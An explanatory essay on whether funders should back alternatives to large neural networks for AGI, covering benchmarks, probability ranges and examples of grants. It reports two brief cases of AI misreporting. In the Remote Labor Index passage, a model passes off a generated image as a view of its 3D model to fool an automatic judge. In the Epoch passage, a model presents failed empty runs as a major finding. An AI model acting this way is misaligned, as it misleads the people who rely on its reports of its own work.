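# Should speculative alternatives to large neural networks be funded if neural networks are expected to reach AGI first?

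## The question a funder faces, and what counts as an alternative

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Many researchers and funders expect the first AGI to be a large neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they expect it soon. Other people work on very different designs with far less money, and they also seek grants and investment. Governments, companies and charitable foundations have to decide whether the forecast is a reason to turn these people down.

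Suppose a foundation's staff hold the common view that AGI will probably be a large neural network and will probably arrive within about five years. A small team asks them for $2 million over four years to build a machine that reasons by logic from explicitly written knowledge, with no neural network. The team is competent and the budget is sensible. Should the foundation fund the project?

The argument for refusing is that if neural networks reach AGI first, the logic machine will come too late to matter, because a neural network will already be doing whatever the team hoped its machine would do. The $2 million could have gone to work on the kind of AGI that people will have to live with. GESDA's *Alternative AI*, an entry in the Geneva foundation's survey of emerging science, likewise predicts that other approaches will probably become "intellectual backwaters" over the next five years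 if the trends behind today's progress hold.

The argument for diversity is that the forecast may be wrong, and a field with all its people and money on one method has nothing to fall back on if that method stalls. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, a white paper for the US Computing Community Consortium, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) add that earlier approaches to AI also seemed final while they dominated, and each gave way to another. US federal money had supported the successors long before anyone could tell which would win. Jensen, Danks and their colleagues are mostly academics, whose field depends on such money, so their argument should be discounted somewhat. The field is certainly concentrated enough to worry about. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) counted papers with large language models in their titles at AAAI, a leading AI conference, and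 found two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

A person can accept both arguments, as GESDA does. Its entry also predicts that if scaling meets a fundamental barrier, the best systems will combine many different kinds of algorithm. People still disagree about how likely that barrier is and what a grant made today would achieve with or without it. The foundation also needs to know how different an approach must be to count as "very different," which requires some idea of what the usual approach consists of.

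### The dominant path

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f, which might for instance replace negative totals with zero:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A single unit can compute very little, so engineers stack units in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. With enough units and the right weights, the network can approximate almost any relation between input and output. The adjustable numbers, called parameters, run to billions or more in a large network.

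Nobody could write billions of weights by hand. Deep learning is the method for finding them in networks of many layers. A training program feeds the network an example, measures the error L in its output, and then works backwards from the output through every layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward calculation is backpropagation. The program then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that reduces the error,

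w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

The transformer, which dates from 2017, is a neural network design. It breaks text into short pieces, and at each layer it calculates how relevant the other pieces are to each piece and mixes in their information in proportion. A large language model (LLM) is nearly always a very large transformer. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, using a large share of everything people have written, and then train it further to follow instructions, reason in steps and act. One common technique for this later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. Senator describes LLMs as another way to capture knowledge. The knowledge is extensive and easy to access, but it is uncurated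 and stored in weights that people can hardly read.

Scaling means giving the same kind of method more computing power, data and parameters. It is attractive because the gains are predictable. Many measures of performance follow a power law or something like one, and Jensen and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. By that rule, going from $10 million to $100 million buys the same improvement as going from $100 million to $1 billion. Returns diminish steeply, but investors know roughly what the next increase in spending will bring, which they can't know for any proposed new kind of AI.

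### Distance from today's models

People who say that AI needs a new paradigm can mean anything from a new training recipe to starting again. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests a way to tell these apart. He arranges the history of LLMs as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks of several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots with human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Any two of today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor, while a chatbot and some other descendant of the 1967 networks may have only a very distant one. The question about a new paradigm is then which most recent ancestor AGI and today's LLMs will turn out to share.

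Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He places the two best-known critics of LLMs at different points on the tree. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the first AGIs may well come from deep learning, though not from LLMs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

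The alternative closest to current practice is a new way to train an LLM, which keeps the transformer but changes how its weights are learned. For example, the model could keep learning from its own successes and failures while in use, whereas current models mostly stop learning when training ends.

A world model is a bigger departure because, although it is still a neural network, language is no longer its core. O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who says such models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", and LeCun, who wants an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". In LeCun's version, the network predicts what situation would follow if the agent took a given action in the present one. The agent uses these predictions to compare many sequences of actions and carries out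 the one with the best predicted result. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, favour world models because such models should let a system plan and take on a new task without examples of it. They pair world models with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting some parts of its data from others. LLMs also begin their training this way, so the two approaches are closely related.

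LeCun's public criticism of LLMs is compatible with the forecast by the foundation's staff. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he calls LLMs a dead end, and he has left Meta to build a company on world models. If his approach produced the first AGI, that AGI would still be a large neural network that came out of deep learning.

Some researchers go further and drop backpropagation while keeping the network. They doubt that brains send a precise error signal back through every layer, so they look for local learning rules. A connection might strengthen when the two units it joins are active together, or each layer might predict the activity of the next and adjust only to reduce its own prediction errors. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and keep memory and computation in the same place, suit such rules. They use little power, but Jensen and colleagues warn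 that their results vary from run to run and from machine to machine, and that the research community around them is small.

Hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, systems combine a network with explicit logic. The network processes noisy data and generates ideas, and the symbolic part checks them or derives their consequences by rule. Google DeepMind used a hybrid to solve geometry problems at the level of human experts. Its network generates an extra point or line to draw, and a logic engine derives everything that follows from it. The two parts are hard to join because a network stores information across a vast number of weights, while logic needs separate symbols, and Jensen and colleagues report that nobody has found a general way to translate between the two. The category is also broad. An LLM that calls a calculator is loosely a hybrid, so a proposal with this label may be very similar to current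 products or very different from them.

The foundation's logic machine belongs at the far end, among systems that don't use learned networks. The classic example is the expert system of the 1980s. Developers encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, reasoned with them. It could reason forwards, applying every rule whose conditions held until nothing new followed, or backwards, starting from a conclusion and looking for rules and facts that would establish it. MYCIN used this approach to diagnose illnesses, and the Cyc project tried to write down common sense in the same form. Senator lists many faults in expert systems: they were unreliable at the edge of their knowledge, could not learn, handled uncertainty badly and cost a lot to maintain.

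Program search is another approach equally far from LLMs. A computer generates candidate programs, runs each on examples of the task, and keeps a short one that fits. The main obstacle is the number of candidates. With ten possible instructions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ programs, and a machine testing a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Researchers therefore look for ways to guide the search. A neural network is an obvious choice, but using one makes the project a hybrid.

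Brain emulation would involve scanning a brain in fine detail, mapping its neurons and their connections, and simulating the result on a computer. It fits the ladder awkwardly because the product would be a very large neural network, but its parameters would come from measuring a brain rather than from training on data.

Some popular labels don't show how far a project departs from LLMs. AAAI (2025), a scholarly society, describes embodied AI as a third tradition beside the symbolic and the neural, based on the view that intelligence develops through a body's interaction with a real environment. That view concerns where experience should come from, and a robot that gathers it may well run on a transformer. Jensen and colleagues also list multi-agent AI among their possible futures, but one of their examples is a team of agents acting as planner, coder and critic, which a developer can assemble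 from existing LLMs in an afternoon. A funder learns more by asking which parts of the LLM recipe a project discards.

Both opening arguments depend on what counts as an alternative. A better training method for LLMs hardly conflicts with the forecast that neural networks will reach AGI first, and a large laboratory could adopt it quickly. But because it relies on deep learning, it would probably fail if deep learning did, so it offers little protection. Purely symbolic systems offer more protection but are a much worse bet if the forecast is right.

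### Different funders, different aims

A frontier company has good reason to refuse to fund most speculative alternatives. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the leading labs will not risk a new paradigm while scaling still brings results, and that if scaling stalls, they will go through the proposals that already exist. That prediction seems about right, though it assumes that somebody else has paid for the proposals. Start-up investors, by contrast, need a return and can get one without AGI. A world model that improves robots or video games could earn them a large return even if an LLM reached AGI first.

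Governments may have their own reasons to fund alternatives. In 2026 the German innovation agency SPRIND opened a €125 million competition for new architectures and training methods, excluding incremental improvements to existing designs (SPRIND, 2026). It aims to produce at least three European laboratories that can compete internationally. SPRIND is worried about dependence on foreign laboratories. Its *Official announcement at EurIPS in Copenhagen* notes that the leading laboratories are almost all American or Chinese, and proposes to leapfrog them instead of joining the LLM race. The agency's reasoning, as reported in The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, is that European teams copying those laboratories on European budgets would lose on cost and speed. So a government may fully accept the forecast that neural networks will reach AGI first and still decline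 to fund LLMs, because it cannot afford to become a leader in them. The plan depends on a new paradigm arriving while it can still change who leads, and on small sums achieving a lot. Each finalist can receive up to €15.5 million in the last stage, while O'Brien reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to the leading developers.

Philanthropists need neither profit nor national advantage, so they can ask what their money adds to what others already spend. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report describes a $3,273 grant to David Reber for work on a deliberately cautious AI agent for which other researchers had proved safety guarantees in theory. Evan Hubinger, the fund manager, suspected that the guarantees were "likely to break in a fundamental way when applied to deep learning". He recommended the grant anyway because the theory might improve understanding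 of what agents are possible, Reber would learn from the work, and he thought the record of Reber's collaborator Michael Cohen deserved support even for ideas Hubinger did not find compelling. None of these reasons requires the design to reach AGI first. However, Hubinger admitted that the small sum had lowered the bar a little.

The purpose of the money matters at least as much as its source. If the foundation with the logic proposal wants to bring about AGI, an approach that gets there second is worth little to it, and the forecast is a strong reason not to fund the team. If the foundation wants to understand intelligence, it matters much less which approach gets there first. The same Long-Term Future Fund had already made larger grants that did not depend on any one architecture. Its *November 2020* (2020) report lists $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical theory of AGI and of how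 to align it with human aims, and up to $150,000 to Richard Ngo for a doctorate on the analogy between human intelligence and AGI.

Safety is harder to assess because it can count for or against funding an alternative. A person can read a symbolic system's rules and follow its derivations, which nobody can do with the weights of an LLM. But this readability improves safety only if people use the system or if something learned from it carries over to the systems they do use. A donor may also fund safety research on an alternative without wanting anyone to build it. *Investigating intersection between mathematical models of human and machine learning*, a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly, includes work on the risks that brain-like AI other than LLMs would pose if it succeeded. The project has money from ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research.

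## How likely advanced AI is to be a large neural network

All of these funders start from the forecast that neural networks will reach AGI first, but people use this to mean at least three things. The narrowest is the LLM claim, that the first AGI will be a scaled-up LLM. The deep-learning claim is wider and says only that the first AGI will use deep learning, so a world model would count, as would a hybrid with a deep-learning network inside it. The widest is the network claim, that the first AGI will contain a large neural network of some kind, so emulated brains and networks that learn without backpropagation would also count.

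Any AGI that made the LLM claim true would make the other two true as well, so the probability can only rise as the claim widens:

P(LLM) ≤ P(deep learning) ≤ P(large neural network)

Suppose someone sees a 60% chance that AGI will be an LLM, a 30% chance that it will be some other product of deep learning, and a 5% chance that it will be some other kind of neural network. That makes 90% for deep learning and 95% for neural networks overall. If a proof showed that LLMs can never become AGI, they would move most of the 60% to other deep-learning designs, and the 95% would hardly change. An argument against LLMs therefore counts against deep learning or neural networks in general only if other networks share the fault it identifies, which is not true of most of the well-known arguments.

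### What LLMs could do by the end of 2026

AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so the best evidence that it will be an LLM is how much of that work LLMs already do and how quickly that share is growing. Three tests allow a comparison of LLMs over time.

| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2) |
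| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The ARC tests matter here because a sceptic designed them. François Chollet, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, so a system deserves little credit for a task it has practised many times. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of a hidden rule that changes one coloured grid into another, and must apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive worlds, like video games without instructions, where the player must discover the goal by acting. People could solve all of these worlds when the test came out. Fable's 79%, reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), comes from the standard set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

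The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best model at 15.8% in mid-2026, and Anthropic reported the 41.3% in November. Better equipment accounts for some of the rise. The Center now gives each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate critic agent that inspects the work and sends it back for revision.

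School competitions are no longer a useful test of AI's mathematical ability. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 US olympiad. Research problems are now a better test. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, and the mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Mowshowitz reported in November that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that constructs a counterexample to settle the invariant subspace problem, a question about linear operators that had been open for decades.

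The models behind these results differ from the first ChatGPT in how they are trained as well as in size. Developers now have models practice on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding exercises and proofs. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the AI news site Transformer credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. The models are still LLMs, since they begin by learning to predict text, but anyone who said in 2022 that LLMs would need a change in training as well as greater size was arguably right.

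### Predictions that the record has overtaken

Other sceptical predictions have done worse. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun argued that LLMs were doomed because they write one piece of text at a time. If each piece has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n pieces stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand and an answer of 10,000 pieces, the formula gives about one chance in 22,000 that the whole answer is correct. The algebra is correct, but the errors are not independent, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, and training on checked answers rewards it for doing so. If errors compounded as the formula assumes, a model would be very unlikely to have produced a correct proof of a research result.

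When Chollet and his colleagues launched a prize for the original ARC test in 2024, they said that progress towards AGI had stalled and that new ideas were needed. LLMs have since reached high scores on both the original test and its successor. Chollet can reply that training models to reason at length was a new idea, which seems fair, but the idea came from within LLM research and spread through the field in a few months.

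A third prediction was that LLMs could not produce anything truly new. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now builds hybrid systems, told Transformer that an LLM is like "a very, very dense net" in which more data and parameters shrink the holes but never close them all. Cao thinks an LLM can recombine what it has stored, but that real novelty requires a set of concepts that keeps changing after training. The counterexamples in mathematics may be recombinations too, but if so, recombination covers much of what research mathematicians do, and Cao's objection is a much weaker forecast of what LLMs will be unable to do. Cao's company presented a strong, light, flexible lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing as an early success for its hybrid. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, and got something similar that looked passable to them,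 although they admit they are not engineers.

Very few researchers have directly disputed the wider claims. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) does, arguing that deep neural networks themselves are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations. The paper predates nearly everything in the table above. Its argument also depends on these limitations being permanent, and several that critics listed in those years lasted about eighteen months.

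### Where LLMs still fall short

Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The unevenness shows when models like these are given a whole job. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave them its own staff's work, from graphic design to planning experiments, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

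They count 65% as a failure because a person must still find and fix the errors. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models. A junior researcher might also leave too little room, but would probably not report the empty runs as the main result.

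Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again. Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, a large improvement for a single month if the two rounds are comparable. The failure of all six models is a little less damning than it sounds, because a test that drops tasks once models master them will keep showing failures. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

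Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that call for judgement. The training method helps explain this, because verifiable rewards depend on a program that can check the answers. A program can check a proof far more easily than whether a floor plan would satisfy a client.

The Center for AI Safety ran into the same difficulty when it built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tested it on newer ones. For GPT-5.5, the judge estimated that 17.9% of projects were good enough, while people accepted 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted a picture from an image generator as a view of its 3D model, and a judge that cannot operate the 3D software will miss this kind of deception. Training a model against such a judge would teach it to deceive the judge more often.

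This is a serious obstacle for the LLM claim if progress on open-ended work depends on reliable automatic judges, but the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which is judged by people, rose from 15.8% to 41.3% within a few months. Either skills from checkable work carry over, or developers have found other ways to train for open-ended work. But AI's work still falls short of the professional's on most projects, and nobody knows whether progress on the last third of them will be as easy as on the first.

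### Text and the physical world

LeCun's current case against LLMs rests on what text leaves out. In an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he compared a model's training text with what a small child sees:

text: 30 trillion pieces × 3 bytes ≈ 100 terabytes

sight: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 100 terabytes

By age four, a child has taken in about as much raw data through their eyes as the largest LLMs get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text contains only a narrow, abstract part of what people know about objects, space and causes.

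The two totals are equal, so the calculation cannot show that LLMs are short of data. Bytes are also a poor measure of knowledge, because one moment of sight is nearly identical to the next, while a page of a physics textbook summarizes centuries of observation. Children who are blind from birth become intelligent adults without any of those 100 terabytes. The argument must therefore depend on the kind of data rather than the amount, but developers already train their leading models on images as well as text.

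LeCun also has a more technical reason for wanting a different design. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) first has a network compress the present scene x and the later scene y into short summaries, s(x) and s(y). A second network, the predictor p, then guesses the later summary from the present one and the action a taken in between. Training reduces the error

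‖p(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

The summaries can omit the leaves but keep the car coming round the corner. However, the network could reduce its error to zero by giving every scene the same empty summary, so researchers have to add another rule that keeps the summaries informative. Transformer reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved particular objects on command, even though it had not seen them before.

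Whether LLMs need any of this depends on what they learn on their own. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. Researchers in a later study trained transformers to give almost flawless driving directions in New York, but when they reconstructed the map implicit in the models, they found nonsensical routes and impossible physics. So a model that predicts well can have an accurate or an inaccurate picture of the world, and its ordinary performance may not reveal which.

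In a speech in Seoul in October, LeCun acknowledged that LLMs do very well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but pointed out that household robots and fully self-driving cars are still missing, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). If AGI means doing nearly all *cognitive* work, an LLM could qualify even if it couldn't load a dishwasher. However, work such as architecture requires a sense of how physical things behave, and the index of freelance projects includes plenty of it.

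Success for JEPA would in any case refute only the LLM claim.

### Learning after training, and from little data

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that LLMs are a dead end, although people often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of scaling. He objects to how LLMs learn. He argues that they mostly imitate what people have written and have no goals of their own in the world, so no outcome there can show that they were wrong. Their weights also stop changing once training ends, whereas an animal learns from the results of its actions for as long as it lives.

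David Silver, Sutton's former student, has taken up this programme. Silver's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and beat the strongest conventional chess program. Silver hopes the same kind of learning can produce general intelligence. But most of life, unlike chess, has no clear winner, so an agent that starts without human text faces the verifier problem from the beginning.

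Neural networks are weak at continual learning because they store everything in the same weights, so adjusting the weights for a new task tends to damage what the network learned before. Sutton and several colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained on a long succession of tasks also gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Their remedy was a fairly modest change within deep learning. They occasionally reset a small number of little-used units while ordinary backpropagation continued.

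LLM developers have partial substitutes for learning during use. A model can keep notes, search documents and use the information in its context without changing its weights, and its developer can release a retrained version every few months. A person who forgot each day's work but kept an excellent diary could do many jobs well, but would struggle in others. If these substitutes prove inadequate, a laboratory could add learning during use to an LLM without abandoning it.

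The inability to learn from little data is a more difficult problem because other neural networks share it with LLMs. Transformer compares the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of learner drivers with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered, plus billions in simulation. Waymo's system is not an LLM, so if slow learning rules out AGI, it also casts doubt on the claim about deep learning.

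There are two decent replies. The first is that the comparison leaves out what the learner brings, including a visual system shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution and sixteen years' experience of moving objects. It would be fairer to compare the learner's 50 hours with the data an already trained network needs to learn one more task, which is often a handful of examples. The second is that models have improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, where they have to learn an unfamiliar game from scratch. Their scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Chollet built these tests to measure efficient learning, so the result bears directly on the dispute, though only for small, tidy environments. His proposed criterion for AGI is tougher. It requires that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for them and hard for machines, and Epoch's staff easily found such tasks in November.

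### Rules and symbols

Gary Marcus's objection predates LLMs and concerns rules that hold for every case. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples that all end in 0. A person sees the rule at once and copies 1011 correctly, but the network gets the last digit wrong because the output unit for that digit was only trained to produce 0, and what the other units learned about copying doesn't carry over to it. Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, as in algebra, where "output = x" applies to any x. He proposes combining networks with symbolic machinery.

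Modern transformers are far better than that small network, partly because they apply the same weights at every position in a text. They can also write and run a program that copies any number, which gives them another way to use variables. Marcus may fairly reply that an LLM with a programming language attached is already half of what he asked for. The December 2026 proof fits his description rather well, because a neural network found the argument and symbolic proof checkers confirmed a formal version of it.

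Marcus's disagreement with the LLM enthusiasts is therefore partly about labels, since an LLM that calls on a logic program is loosely a hybrid too. It would satisfy the deep-learning claim whether it is called an LLM or a hybrid. Marcus's view would count against that claim only if the symbolic part did nearly everything, and there is little sign of such a system.

Doubts about the LLM route extend well beyond these four men. *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, gives several reasons to doubt what AEI, a Washington think tank, described as the conventional wisdom that AGI will emerge from ever larger language models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that a number of China's senior scientists also consider exclusive reliance on large generative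 models ill-advised. This literature broadly supports pursuing several courses to AGI, which one can favour while thinking that nearly all of them involve neural networks.

### What researchers said when someone asked them

In AAAI's survey of AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This is the most frequently cited statistic in the dispute, and sceptics treat it as decisive.

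The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer; just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. The 76% therefore probably describes a smaller group who cared enough about AGI to answer. The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, dates its publication to March 2025. All the scores in the table above are more recent.

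News coverage changed the apparent meaning of the survey question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling LLMs in particular would lead to AGI. Fortune (2025) kept the original wording but placed it beside LeCun's remark that "just scaling up LLMs" would not reach human-level AI, and suggested that most academics agreed with him. They may well have, but the question covered "current approaches", which include more than LLMs, and only "scaling up", which is just one way of improving them. A respondent who expected AGI to be an LLM with one more important training method could honestly have answered "unlikely".

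In the same survey, 73% of those who answered rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important for making AI more factual, more than for any other approach listed. For trustworthiness, the figure was 77%, again the highest. Many respondents evidently doubted that current networks will scale to AGI but still wanted research on better ones.

One result does favour a larger departure. Of those who answered the question about reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, and 24.8% put the share at three-quarters or more. It isn't obvious what half of a system means, but most of these respondents expected a hybrid, which counts against the LLM claim and leaves room for a large network in the other half. They also answered before LLMs began to settle famous open problems in mathematics,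 where one would most expect symbolic techniques to be needed. Asking the same people the same questions today and comparing their answers would be very informative.

Later forecasters rarely say which method they expect to produce AGI. AEI noted that Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved its expected date for AGI from March 2030 to November 2032 during 2025, but that forecast covers only the date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the most useful exception. He gave about a 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, and thought that existing techniques might otherwise scale up with some innovation. His laboratory sells LLMs but made its name with other methods, so his bias is harder to guess than most. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the age of scaling gave way in 2025 to another age of research, "just with big computers". Both men expect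 new ideas to matter, and expect those ideas to be developed within neural networks.

### A range for each claim

The following figures are judgements, not calculations, and they assume that somebody does eventually build AGI.

A probability of 50–80% seems defensible for the LLM claim. Hassabis's estimate supports the lower end, but LLMs could be missing an important idea and still lead to AGI once it is added. For example, everybody would probably still call a model an LLM if it had a better way to learn during use. The speed of improvement on ARC-AGI-3 and on freelance work supports the upper end. Rival designs would also have little time to catch up if AGI comes within about five years, and Transformer gives this as a reason why LLMs are increasingly likely to get there first. The main reasons to stay below 80% are that LLMs are weak at work that no program can check and that confident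 people have a long history of being wrong about AI. The probability is lower, perhaps 25–50%, if the claim is that scaling alone will be enough, with no important new training method.

A probability of 90–97% is reasonable for the deep-learning claim. LeCun's and Silver's designs would both satisfy it, as would most hybrids. The claim would be false only if another approach beat deep learning despite starting from scratch, or if the networks inside AGI learned in a very different way. The best reason to take that possibility seriously is that current networks learn inefficiently.

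We estimate a 95–99% chance that advanced AI will be a large neural network. The main evidence is Alexander's point about the human brain, though biological neurons differ considerably from artificial ones. Designers of symbolic systems and program searches also have a strong incentive to include a neural network in them. The remaining 1–5% covers purely symbolic systems, such as the foundation's logic machine, and designs nobody has thought of yet, including any that an LLM generates first.

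## How a forecast should change a budget

The foundation's staff still have to turn a probability of 1–5% or less into a decision about the logic machine and its $2 million.

The case for refusing starts from the fact that a project does most of its good if its approach turns out to matter. The logic machine could be worth a great deal if AGI is symbolic, and probably not much if AGI is a transformer. Symbolic AGI looks unlikely, so the project's expected value is low. Let p be the chance that the approach matters, v the project's value if it does, and u its value if it doesn't. Then

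expected value = p·v + (1 − p)·u

Suppose, with invented figures, that the logic machine would do $400 million worth of good if symbolic methods mattered and $500,000 worth if they didn't, because the team would still train a few people and publish some usable ideas. If the probability p that symbolic methods matter is 5%, the grant is worth about $20 million, or ten times its cost. At 1% it is worth $4.5 million. At 0.1% it is worth about $900,000, which is less than half its cost, and most of that value comes from the training and published ideas.

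The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the staff also need to know what else the $2 million could do. A grant worth $4.5 million is a bad choice if the same money would do $10 million of good in research on neural networks, but a good one if that field already has more money than it can use well.

### Planning around known methods

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later helped develop RLHF, made an influential version of this argument in 2016. He thought that research on alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its designers intend, should probably focus most on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that developers build from known methods without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought this even though he claimed only that the probability of prosaic AGI was more than 10%.

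He could start from such a modest figure because he had reasons besides the forecast. Researchers can begin work on prosaic AGI now because they already know roughly what the code would look like, whereas they can't design experiments on a method nobody has thought of. He also expected much of the work to carry over to whatever AGI people build, which will probably use some of the same techniques.

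Timing was another reason. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment research matters perhaps ten times more if AGI comes within 15 years than if it comes later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. An early AGI is also more likely to be prosaic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI has a 20% chance of coming early and would then be prosaic with 80% probability, while a late AGI would be prosaic with 20% probability. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is 32%. If the early cases count ten times as much, its share of everything at stake is

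(10 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (10 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 63%

A researcher can think that AGI will probably need new ideas and still have good reason to spend most of their time on AGI that could be built without them.

Christiano also put an upper limit on the loss from guessing wrong. In the worst case, each possible design of AGI needs completely different safety research. If the most likely design has probability p, someone working on it has probability p of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would be better by a factor of 1/p. That factor is 10 if p is 10%. For LLMs, a probability of 50–80% seems defensible, which makes the factor between 1.25 and 2, so it would be hard to justify waiting for better information.

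Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies alignment, thought that nobody could make prosaic AGI safe without understanding intelligence far more deeply. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution. He added that strong evidence that prosaic AGI could not be made safe would be valuable, and was probably necessary before AI researchers would seriously move to a different approach. If he was right, funding research on neural network safety could produce the best case for alternatives.

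This argument is about studying an AGI that other people will build. It gives a safety researcher little reason to work on logic machines, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should pay to build one.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving, reasoned similarly. Its staff wrote on the page for its AI Fellowship that they judged which research was likely to be important by imagining powerful AI built with the general methods in most common use, considering how it might fail to do what its designers intended, and looking for research that would help. They also encouraged applicants to propose topics that weren't on their list.

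A later call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, due in January 2022, was stricter. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who explained the reasoning behind it, restricted it to scenarios in which developers build advanced AI from large neural networks. Applicants could request up to $1 million per project over two years to measure risks, improve human feedback, study what happens inside networks, or make models more truthful. The grants totaled $16,604,737, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022).

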